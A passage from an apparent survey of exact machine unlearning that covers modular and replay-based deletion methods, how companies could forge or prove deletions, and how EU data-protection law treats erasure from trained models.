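A company using SISA with a large language model would have to store many copies of the model and run all of them to answer each question. Retraining one of them could also interrupt the service. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) address the retraining problem in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* with S3T, a method that lets the company switch off part of a fine-tuned model and keep using the rest.

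S3T relies on a common fine-tuning technique called LoRA. The developer freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable module to each layer. If a layer's weights form a *d* × *d* matrix, the module consists of a *d* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *d* matrix, with *r* much smaller than *d*. The developer adds their product to the frozen matrix. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the module has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Setting either small matrix to zero switches the module off and restores the layer's pretrained behaviour.

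As in SISA, the company divides its fine-tuning data into shards and slices. For each shard, it trains the final layer's module on slice 1 and freezes it. It then trains the preceding layer's module on slices 1 and 2, and so on back through the network. A module trained on slices 1 to 3 can't contain influence from slice 4. If someone's record is in slice 4, the company switches off the first module trained on that slice and all those trained after it, without retraining anything.

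A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every module. The company therefore trains several versions of the model for each shard, each using the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last version still has working modules for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion affects slice 2, the company switches to the third version, which still has slices 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training more versions than there are slices doesn't increase the expected number of deletions before the model needs complete retraining, although it can improve accuracy in the meantime.

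Training the modules slice by slice had little effect on quality. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama language models to follow instructions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 43.6% with S3T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

In a test with 5 shards of 32 slices each, training 8 versions per shard also let S3T handle 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed retraining. Over 1,000 deletion requests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and complete retraining after every request took 25 times as long. However, S3T requires extra training before the company puts the model into use.

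Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call S3T exact because no part of the model still in use was trained on the deleted record. S3T fits the definition based on retraining less closely, since a deletion also removes the influence of every other record in the affected slice, whereas retraining from scratch would keep those records. This makes little difference to the person whose record was deleted, but the model becomes less accurate as deletions accumulate. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model had memorised the same record, switching off the modules would leave that memory in place.

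### Removing a whole dataset

FlexOlmo applies a similar idea to much larger bodies of text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without sharing their data, and that may later want to withdraw.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain several alternative subnetworks called experts. For each word or word fragment, a component called the router selects which experts to use. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so every dataset can influence every part. FlexOlmo's developers instead first train a model on public text. Each organisation then copies that model's expert and trains the copy on its own data, keeping the public expert and all the shared parts frozen. It also trains a row of numbers that the router uses to determine when to select the new expert. The developers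 then combine the experts and their router rows into one model. To withdraw a dataset, they remove its expert and router row.

Shi and colleagues built a version with 37 billion parameters. They used seven datasets to represent private collections, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tests, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41%. It also did about 10% better than separately trained models combined by earlier methods.

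Dropping an expert gives the same model that the developers would have built without its dataset, as long as nothing else in the model depends on that dataset. The router can depend on it if the developers take the optional step of improving the router with further training on public documents that resemble the private ones. They choose those documents with a classifier trained on the private data, so the router may retain some of that data's influence after the expert is gone. To remove that influence, they would need to undo the further training or repeat it without the withdrawn dataset.

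The guarantee covers whole datasets from the contributing organisations, but not the public training text. To delete one document from its dataset, an organisation would have to retrain its expert without that document or remove the expert altogether. Any copy of the document in the public text would remain. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news articles from the public web text, so any article it missed could still influence the shared parts of the model.

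Many modular models don't isolate data this strictly. In DEMix, an earlier design, each kind of text has its own experts, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that all the data also update a set of shared parameters. Removing an expert leaves behind what those parameters learned from its data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, removes them, and then applies a light round of approximate unlearning to clean up what remains. It evaluates the resulting model on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, but WMDP scores can't establish that the model matches one retrained without the hazardous data.

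### Subtracting one person's fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues found a way to use subtraction with neural networks. Suppose 500 people contribute data for fine-tuning a language model. The developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model separately on each person's data and records how much each weight changed. The developer then adds all 500 sets of changes to the pretrained weights to get one merged model. To remove one person, the developer repeats the fine-tuning on that person's data, gets the same changes as before, and subtracts them from the merged model. The subtraction is valid because nobody's changes depended on anyone else's data.

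This requires far less work than fine-tuning one model on everybody's data. If all 500 people leave one at a time, the developer repeats the fine-tuning for one person per request, about 500 times in total. With a single model, each departure requires retraining on the data of everyone who remains, which adds up to about 125,000 people's data, or 250 times as much.

Merging many models tends to make each person's changes less effective, because the changes move the weights in different directions. Some methods restore accuracy by storing a mask for each person that records which merged changes to use when serving them. However, these methods calculate the masks from the merged model, so every mask depends on everybody's data. To remove one of the 500 people exactly, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning for the other 499.

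Kuo and colleagues' own method, SIFT-Masks, avoids this dependence. Before any fine-tuning, the developer chooses a random direction, up or down, for each weight. Each person's fine-tuning can move a weight only in its chosen direction. The person's mask records which weights moved, so it depends only on the random directions and that person's data. Each mask uses one bit per weight, so 500 masks take about as much space as 16 full models.

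On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, plain merging gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.09, compared with 0.94 for SIFT-Masks. Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 models. The starting models in the main experiments were small, with 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The developer needs the person's data to carry out the deletion, so it must keep the data until then. It must also reproduce the original fine-tuning exactly, because any difference would leave a residue in the merged model. Like S3T, the method covers fine-tuning only.

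### Replaying the training run

A developer can also train a model in the ordinary way and record the run in enough detail to repeat it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this with language models. During training, the system logs the examples used at each step, the random seeds and the learning rate, and it saves regular checkpoints. When someone asks for deletion, the developer finds the first step that used their data, loads a checkpoint from before that step and repeats the rest of the run without the data.

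Leaving out an example would change the size of its batch, which can alter the calculations for the other examples in it. The replay therefore replaces the example with a dummy that has no weight in training. The system also adds up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them. If it averaged them, removing one example from a batch of four would raise the weight of each remaining example from a quarter to a third.

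Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that gave the deleted examples no weight from the start. Every model weight matched for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a random 5% of its examples deleted, and for a smaller Llama model with 400 of its 4,000 TOFU examples deleted. The replay and the comparison run shared much of their code, so their agreement can't rule out an error common to both.

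The replay matches retraining in which the deleted examples leave gaps in the schedule. A company that had never collected those 400 examples would have packed the remaining ones into full batches and probably obtained slightly different weights. In tests on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, packing the batches this way produced different weights in all four cases. The developer therefore has to say which kind of retraining the replay matches.

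Replay often saves very little time. Suppose a run uses each example once and the deleted examples fall at *m* random points. These points divide the run into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the developer can skip only the first. The developer must therefore repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint just before the first deleted example. That is half the run for one deletion and 95% for 20. For the larger Pythia model, the original run took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136. Replay saves more when all the deleted examples come late in training.

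The guarantee covers only the part of training that the developer logged. These experiments began with models that others had already pretrained, so they couldn't be used to unlearn any pretraining data. They also used a single graphics processor, whereas developers train large models on many at once. The log can also be a privacy problem because it keeps an identifier for every deleted example. Abdullah X suggests replacing these identifiers with coded markers if they could reveal who someone is.

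### Rounding and bit-for-bit equality

Computers store a model's weights with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order of addition can affect the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

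Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the batch size, and sometimes between two runs on the same machine. Changing the order can slightly change the result. Each training step builds on the previous one, so these small differences can make the weights drift apart. To prevent this, Abdullah X fixed the model of processor, the software versions and the random seeds, and turned off features that can make calculations vary. Even so, the developers of PyTorch, the software used in those experiments, warn that results may not be reproducible across releases, platforms or devices.

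Rounding also affects deletion by subtraction. On the three-digit machine, the records 0.4 and 100 have a stored total of 100. Subtracting 100 leaves 0, but retraining on the remaining record gives 0.4. Similarly, subtracting a person's changes from a merged model can leave a small error that depends on their data, even if the developer reproduces those changes perfectly. Kuo and colleagues' argument for exactness assumes that addition and subtraction introduce no rounding. A company can meet this condition for simple totals by storing them as whole numbers, for example in millionths of a unit, which add and subtract without rounding as long as they fit in the available storage.

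The definition of exact unlearning compares probability distributions, so two runs don't generally have to agree bit for bit. Variation in the order in which numbers are added can count as part of the randomness of training. Retraining and SISA can therefore be exact even if the company could never produce the same weights twice, provided it retrains under the same conditions. Bit-for-bit equality matters more when an outsider wants to check a deletion by repeating it. If the outsider's weights differ slightly from the company's, the cause could be rounding or a failure to remove the data.

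## Proving that specific data were deleted

The definition of exact unlearning doesn't require anyone to be able to check that it happened. A patient who asks a company to delete her record sees only a message saying that it has. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons a company might skip unlearning, which are that it takes computing power and that the new model may be less accurate than the old one. An honest company also needs evidence, since it may have a legal duty to show that it complied. The unlearning procedure therefore needs an added method of verification.

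### Three claims about a deletion

A company that reports a "verified deletion" could be making any of these claims:

- **Storage:** it has erased the record from its databases and backups.
- **Procedure:** it ran a stated procedure correctly, such as retraining one SISA shard without the record.
- **Influence:** the model it now uses carries no influence from the record.

One claim can be true while another is false. If the company erases the file and keeps the old model, only the storage claim is true. If it retrains without the record but keeps the file on a spare disk, the storage claim is false and the other two are true. An outsider can rarely confirm the storage claim, because inspecting one disk can't rule out copies elsewhere. Eisenhofer and colleagues call secure erasure a non-trivial problem in itself, and they don't try to prove it with their method.

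To show that deleted data no longer influence a model, a company usually shows that it ran a certain procedure and relies on a mathematical proof that the procedure is exact. If the procedure is only approximate, proving that the company ran it doesn't establish how much influence remains. Exact procedures also have conditions. *Forget Unlearning* shows that even complete retraining may not protect a deleted record if people chose what to delete after seeing the company's published models.

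### Forging a training log

The patient's representative could ask the company for a log of the retraining. Researchers originally designed such a log, called a proof of learning, so that a model's owner could show that they had trained it. It contains checkpoints, the batch of examples for each training step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the step on the logged batch and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Rounding differs between machines, so the verifier accepts any distance below a small tolerance, ε. If every step passes and no batch contains the patient's record, the log appears to show that the company trained the model without it.

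Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that such a log can't establish this. Their argument has five steps:

1. A training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch. (A record's gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly alter the error on that record.)
2. Different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same.
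3. The company has the full log of the original training. It can find each step that used the patient's record and substitute a batch that omits the record but has nearly the same average.
4. The verifier has to tolerate some error, so the altered log passes.
5. The checkpoints are identical in both logs, including the final model. The same weights therefore come with one valid log that contains the record and another that doesn't, so neither the weights nor the log can prove that the company trained without it.

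Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward the average of each batch. The company trains on a batch containing 4 and 10, whose average is 7, so *w* moves to 3.5. The owner of the record 10 then asks the company to delete it. The company leaves *w* at 3.5 and changes the log to say that the batch contained 6 and 8, which also average 7. A verifier who repeats the logged step gets 3.5, so the check doesn't reveal that the company trained on 10.

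Proof of learning was meant to stop cheating by people who steal a finished model. They have no training log, so they would have to invent every step leading to the model. A company that wants to avoid unlearning has an easier task, because it already has a genuine log and only has to alter a few entries.

Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make forging easier. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single record, added up over all the weights. The average over a batch of *b* independently drawn records has variance σ²/*b*, so by Chebyshev's inequality

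Pr[the batch's update is at least ε from the mean update] ≤ σ² / (*b*ε²).

If the original batch and a substitute both fall within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and *b* = 1,000, each batch has at least a 90% chance of falling within 0.1 of the mean. The company can also draw many substitutes and keep the best one. As *b* grows, the probability that the company can forge a complete log of fixed length approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero. For batches of ordinary size, the bound is weak for a long log, because the 90% is multiplied by itself once for every step.

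They also tried forging individual steps on LeNet5, a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They picked steps whose batch contained a chosen image, drew random batches without it, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from a set of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

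Forging a log this way can take more computation than honest retraining. If the company tries 400 substitutes for each step that used the record, and the original training made ten passes through the data, hiding that record takes about 4,000 gradient calculations. Retraining on 60,000 images in batches of 1,000 takes only 600. With 10 million images, retraining takes 100,000, so forging takes less computation. A company might also forge a log to keep the old model's accuracy.

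Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning isn't well defined in terms of weights or logs, and that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Their argument is stronger about evidence than about definitions. Forging shows that retraining *could* have produced the company's model, whereas exact unlearning requires every possible model to be as likely as it would be under retraining. Thudi and colleagues reply that the company could choose its batch probabilities to make the two distributions match, but that would change the training algorithm, which the definition holds fixed. Exact unlearning is therefore still well defined, though nobody can verify it by inspecting one model.

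### How hard forging is in practice

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the answer depends on whether the forged update has to match exactly or only nearly. They found efficiently checkable conditions under which no other set of training examples gives exactly the same update at a particular checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including ones that count as forgeable under the earlier method. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) lists 25 checkpoints of LeNet5, 25 of a small ResNet and 5 of a small VGG, all image classifiers. All 55 checkpoints are unforgeable when the gradients are stored with 26 bits of precision.

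The test looks at the last binary digit of the stored numbers. This can be enough because that digit shows whether a number is an odd or even multiple of the smallest unit the computer can store. If two different batches of the same size had exactly the same total gradient, the gradients of the records that appear in only one of the batches would have to add up to an even multiple of that unit for every weight. This would have to happen by coincidence across many thousands of weights. If no group of records meets the condition for every weight, no two different batches of the same size can give the same update.

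This helps the patient only if the verifier can use a small enough tolerance. Baluta found that differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, grew into clearly different models over five passes through the data. If the verifier continued training from a forged step, it would also get a different model, but the same might happen with an honest step repeated on another machine. The verifier can avoid this by checking one step at a time from the saved checkpoints. It then has to distinguish forging error from ordinary rounding error. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* compared the two on several kinds of hardware and found that existing forging attacks produce errors orders of magnitude larger than rounding does, so a verifier could set the tolerance between the two. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*,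 aim to control the variation between machines, which would allow an even smaller tolerance.

A forger who needs an exact match could try inventing new records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that infinitely many batches may give the same gradient if their entries can be any real numbers. Finding one made of valid data is much harder, since pixel values, for example, must lie between 0 and 255.

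These results make a detailed log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggested. They don't do the same for the final weights alone, because the tests need the checkpoints and batches. A better attack might also still defeat the tests. Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forging and verification, and accepted that a verifier might settle for a check that defeats every known attack.

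Copies of the deleted record are a harder problem. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) distinguishes replacing the whole batch from replacing only the deleted record. If the rest of the batch stays the same, the replacement must have nearly the same gradient as the deleted record. An identical copy elsewhere in the training data has exactly the same gradient, so swapping it in produces no error.

### A cryptographic proof

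In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the company proves that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The protocol uses two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A *SNARK* is a short proof that a computation was correct, which other people can check without seeing the computation's private inputs, here the training data and the model.

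Before training, the company and its users agree on the algorithms and settings for initializing the model, training it and unlearning data. The settings can include a random seed, which fixes every random choice in advance, so the company can't search for convenient batches as a forger would.

The company next publishes a *commitment*, which consists of hashes of the model, the training data, the list of deleted records and any other information needed to continue training. The hashes don't reveal the data unless someone can guess the records and check the guesses against the hashes. The company can't later substitute another dataset, because its hash would be different. At the start, the training data and the deletion list are empty.

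When the company adds the 10,000 patient records, it trains the model and publishes a new commitment with a *proof of training*. The proof shows that the new model came from running the agreed training algorithm on the committed data, that none of the added records were on the deletion list, and that the list hasn't changed. Without it, the company could show a correct deletion from another model unrelated to the patient.

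After the patient asks for deletion, the company runs the agreed unlearning algorithm, moves the hash of her record from the training data to the deletion list, and publishes another commitment. The *proof of unlearning* shows that the company did all of this correctly and removed nothing from the deletion list.

Finally, the patient receives a *proof of non-membership*, which shows that her record is not in the new training data. The other proofs guarantee that nothing on the deletion list is in the training data, so the company only has to prove that her record is on the list. It stores the list as a chain of hashes, each calculated from the previous hash and the next record. The company gives the patient the part of the chain she needs to recalculate the final hash from her own record. If her result matches the published commitment, her record is on the list.

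The company could still try to put the record back later, so the patient has to check the proof for every later update or trust an auditor to do it. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that, if the hash and the SNARK are secure, a company has a negligible chance of proving that it deleted a record and then adding the same record back without failing a check.

The protocol proves that the company correctly ran whichever unlearning algorithm the parties agreed on. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested it with retraining and with two approximate methods. One approximate method subtracts the training updates computed from the deleted record but ignores their effect on later steps. A valid proof for that method shows that the company did the subtraction correctly, even though some of the record's influence may remain.

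The main obstacle is cost. On a server with two processors and 256 GB of memory, Eisenhofer and colleagues made three passes through 100 synthetic records, each with 10 measurements. Proving the training took these times:

| Model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
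| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 adjustable numbers. For the linear model, proving the deletion of 10 records by retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the faster of the two approximate methods. The proof of non-membership took less than a second. Another version of the proof system cut the checking time to one second, but the user first had to spend about eight minutes on preparation, and making the proof took 34 minutes.

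Proof time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, proving the training of a linear model on 10,000 patients with 50 measurements each would take a day and a half. Dividing the data into 20 SISA shards would reduce the time to prove a single deletion to about two hours, since the company would only have to prove the retraining of one shard. Such a model is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't try to optimise the proof system and expected advances in cryptography to make it faster.

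*zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a more recent system of this kind that defends against two forging attacks. In one, the company controls the supposedly random choice of batches. In the other, it replaces each deleted record with the most similar remaining record of the same class. *zkUnlearner* also counts a forgery as successful when the substitute batch differs in size from the original, since the deleted record's effect remains either way.

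Proving which records a computation used doesn't prove where those records came from. Thudi and colleagues point out that a company could use what it knows about the deleted data to construct substitutes, train on them, and still produce valid proofs. They suggest that preventing this would require restrictions on where training data may come from.

### Trusted hardware

Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, rely on a special processor instead of a mathematical proof of each calculation. Intel's SGX creates an *enclave*, a region of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program and data inside the enclave. A user who trusts Intel can check the signature and conclude that the company training the model ran that program without interference. The processor runs the training directly, which avoids the enormous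 overhead of proving every multiplication.

Weng and colleagues consider three ways for a company to cheat. It could present a model that never learned from the patient's record, run the unlearning incorrectly, or unlearn one model while continuing to answer customers with another. Their system therefore has the company prove, before any deletion, that the model it is using learned from the record. After a request, the company proves that it ran the unlearning correctly and that its new predictions come from the resulting model. An auditor with its own enclave can keep checking the predictions later. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave proving which model makes the predictions to separate proof systems, so a company could pass all the checks in their protocol and still serve the old model.

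Weng and colleagues use SISA for the unlearning because it deletes data completely and is faster than retraining from scratch. But SISA is hard to fit into an enclave because the data and models are often large, and the enclaves in common use at the time gave programs only about 94 MB of memory. Weng and colleagues therefore keep the data and checkpoints in ordinary storage, while the enclave keeps a small secret value for each model and uses it to detect tampering.

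The user has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips. Weng and colleagues leave out attacks that steal an enclave's secret keys by observing side effects, such as memory access patterns, and attacks that hijack the running program. Someone with a stolen signing key could produce false statements that look genuine. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention that enclaves are difficult to use for machine learning on graphics processors, which are used to train large models.

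### Testing a model from outside

Most users have access only to a model's answers. In their survey, Xue and colleagues call tests based on those answers *behavioural*, and tests based on the weights or quantities calculated from them *parametric*. Behavioural tests need far less cooperation from the company but support much weaker conclusions.

A *membership inference* test tries to tell whether a model trained on a particular record. It often relies on the model's confidence, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. This works best for unusual records. In the earlier example of a cat mislabelled "chair", a model that trained on the photograph is 95 times as likely to answer "chair" as one that didn't. For the ordinary photograph of a cat, a correct answer is only 1.01 times as likely, so it provides almost no evidence that the model trained on the photograph.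 More sensitive tests use the model's exact probabilities, but they still find little evidence of a typical record.

Users can make their data easier to detect by marking it before they hand it over. For example, someone might add a small coloured square to her photographs and give them all the same wrong label. A model trained on enough of them learns to connect the square with that label, an association known as a backdoor. After the company reports that it has deleted her photographs, she tests the model on five new pictures with the square. If there are ten possible labels and a model without the backdoor would give the planted one a tenth of the time, the chance of it giving that label to all five pictures is 1 in 100,000. If all five get the label, she has strong evidence that the company didn't remove her photographs.

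The method works only if the user planted the mark before training and the model learned it. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that these tests are probabilistic and lack a theory of when they work. Users should check that the mark has an effect before the deletion, because otherwise the lack of an effect afterwards is not evidence that the data were deleted.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that the data were deleted than failing is that they were kept. The company may have suppressed the relevant answers without removing the data, or given the tester access to a different model. Xue and colleagues report that verification methods have weaknesses that a company could exploit to keep the data and still pass. They also cite work by Jeon and others in which the same model passed one test and failed another, so a company could publish only the favorable results.

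A model may fail a deletion test even after exact unlearning, because similar records in the retain set can make it respond to the deleted record as if it had been trained on it. To tell whether the company failed to unlearn, the tester would need to know how a model retrained without the record behaves, and possibly only the company can train that model.

### When an unlisted copy remains

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a record that arrived from two hospitals, the company stored each copy under that hospital's own identifier and lists only hospital A's copy for deletion. It retrains exactly and produces every proof in Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol.

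All the proofs are valid, even though the new model has trained on the copy from hospital B. The protocol adds an identifier to each record before hashing it, so the two copies have different hashes. The proof of non-membership covers only the copy from hospital A. Weng and colleagues' enclave would give the same assurance, because it too checks the deletion of the data it was told to delete.

An outside test might do better here. If the patient had planted a mark in her data, both hospitals' copies could carry it, and the model would still respond to it. A membership inference test might also still detect her record. Neither result would show where the remaining copy was, and the company could truthfully say that it had deleted what it was asked to delete.

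Eisenhofer and colleagues recognise a deliberate version of this problem, in which a dishonest company adds the deleted data again under an invented user's name, but they leave it outside the scope of their protocol. They suggest a public log of all added data as one remedy, so that an auditor can compare new records with deleted ones. If the log included hashes of each record's contents without the identifiers, identical copies would be easy to find. A copy with the date written in another format would have a different hash and would have to be found by other means.

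Finding a match also doesn't settle whether the company should delete it. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an honest user might have the same data as someone else. Two patients can have the same age, blood pressure and diagnosis. The company may be entitled to keep the matching record if it belongs to another patient, but if it is a second copy of the first patient's record, her request should cover it. The proof system couldn't distinguish the two records, so the company has to find out whom each one describes before it writes the forget set.

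## How exact unlearning fits privacy law and compliance

Even when the company knows which records describe the patient, it may not have to remove them from its model. That depends on the law. Neither the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the US law behind orders to destroy models names exact unlearning as a requirement. In the EU, the case for it rests on four more general claims:

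1. A person can demand that a company erase her data.
2. A trained model may itself contain her data.
3. Producing the model again without her data is the clearest way to erase them from it.
4. The company must be able to show what it did.

All four are open to objections, some of them strong.

### The right to erasure

The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a *controller*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, reviewed how controllers handle erasure requests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises Article 17, under which a person can have her data erased on any of six grounds:

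- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- She withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She successfully objects to the use of her data, or she objects to direct marketing.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child on the basis of consent.

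The patient has a good claim if the company trained on her record with her consent and she has now withdrawn it. Her claim is weaker if the company relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. She would then have to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company could refuse if it had compelling reasons to continue.

A controller can also refuse erasure under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and official tasks, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. Each exception applies only as far as the controller needs the data for the protected purpose. A hospital that must keep medical files for ten years can refuse to erase a patient's file, but that duty doesn't oblige it to train a model on the file. The patient might therefore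 still have a claim about the model even if she can't have the file erased. Exact unlearning suits this situation because it can remove her data from the model's training while the hospital keeps the file.

Few people seem to use the right to erasure. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned controllers about erasure, and 764 controllers replied. Most had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. At that rate, a company using SISA could retrain one shard for each request without much trouble. But more than half of the replies came from public bodies such as local councils, so the figures may be a poor guide to how many requests a company that trained a language model on the web would receive.

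### When a model contains personal data

The right to erasure covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The patient's record in the database clearly qualifies. The company might argue that the model doesn't, because it contains only weights.

In September 2024, the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that they are not always anonymous, because a model's parameters may have absorbed information that someone could retrieve. Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model. The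 assessment must consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

Some models fail this test by design, such as one trained on recordings of a particular person's voice to imitate it. For others, the answer depends partly on who has access, so an authority may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the authority can't confirm from the company's documentation that the model is anonymous, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

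The legal test concerns what someone could learn about a person from the model, while exact unlearning concerns whether her record affected it, so a model can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, the average blood pressure of 10,000 patients depends on every patient but alone reveals almost nothing about any of them. It would probably count as anonymous, but exact unlearning of one patient's record would still require the company to recalculate it. Conversely, exact unlearning of one record doesn't make a model anonymous, because someone might still extract information about the other 9,999 patients.

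If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. According to the EDPB, this holds even if a company trained the model unlawfully, as long as it can show that the model's later operation involves no personal data. A patient could then have her record erased from the training data but couldn't use Article 17 to make the company retrain. This is the most serious gap in the legal case for exact unlearning. A company may find it cheaper to make its model anonymous once, perhaps with differential privacy, than to unlearn a record every time someone asks.

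Kris Shrishak takes a stricter view in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a study that the Board commissioned and published in January 2025. He argues that erasure means deleting both the record and its influence on the model, so even a differentially private model needs some unlearning. He suggests that a company could let requests accumulate, then delete the model and train a new one, again with differential privacy. The study represents his own views, so the Board's opinion is the better guide to how authorities will decide.

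Sometimes a chatbot looks up the patient's details in a connected database or on the web, and the model does not contain them. Removing them from the database is an ordinary deletion.

### Retraining, filters and refusals

If the model contains the patient's data, the company must choose how to erase them. Shrishak concludes that deleting the model and training a new one on the remaining data is an effective way to implement the right to erasure, but it is expensive for large models and works only if the developer still has the training data.

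Retraining can also correct mistakes. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Shrishak treats correction as erasing the old data and adding the new. If the patient's record contained the wrong diagnosis, a company using SISA could make both changes when it retrained her shard.

Shrishak calls SISA the best-known way to avoid retraining a whole neural network, and describes efficient methods for some simpler models. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the developer stores statistics about the training data at each question, it can remove a record without rebuilding the whole tree. Recommendation systems that compare people with similar tastes also suit exact unlearning well, because each person has usually bought or rated only a few of the items.

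He is more doubtful about approximate methods because they lack strong guarantees. Developers often test them with membership inference, which tries to guess whether a record was in the training data, and count a deletion as successful if the guesses are no better than chance. But a well-built model may resist membership inference even before any deletion, so passing the test doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

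Shrishak also questions whether a retrained model is the right standard, since training is partly random. The definition of exact unlearning already allows for this randomness by comparing probability distributions of models.

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, describes retraining as the most effective response but allows a controller to do less when retraining would be disproportionate. The controller weighs the sensitivity of the data, and the harm their disclosure could cause, against the cost and difficulty of removing them. In one example, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that accurately describes the roles of public figures. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement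 of someone's claim. The controller must in principle propose a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, a form of suppression. The filter must be effective and hard to circumvent. The CNIL prefers a general rule that detects and disguises personal data over a list of people who have objected, because a model that avoids certain names could reveal who is on the list. Shrishak warns that users can easily get around many such restrictions, especially if they have the model's weights. A filter on the company's own servers is harder to remove than one that comes with a downloadable model.

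The 2024 version of the French guidance, the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, told controllers to consider retraining whenever it wasn't disproportionate. The 2026 version keeps this balancing test but adds filters as an alternative and puts more weight on the cost of retraining. It also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

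The cost of exact unlearning can therefore affect what the law requires. A company that trained its model with SISA might have to grant a deletion request that a company with one large model could refuse. On its own, this would reward developers for making deletion difficult. But the GDPR also requires data protection by design, and Shrishak considers choosing a training method that makes erasure easier part of that duty.

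The EDPB also mentions unlearning as a possible extra safeguard for developers who rely on legitimate interests. Developers could let people report when a model has reproduced their data, then try unlearning techniques on the reported cases. The Board doesn't say that the techniques must be exact.

### Showing that the erasure happened

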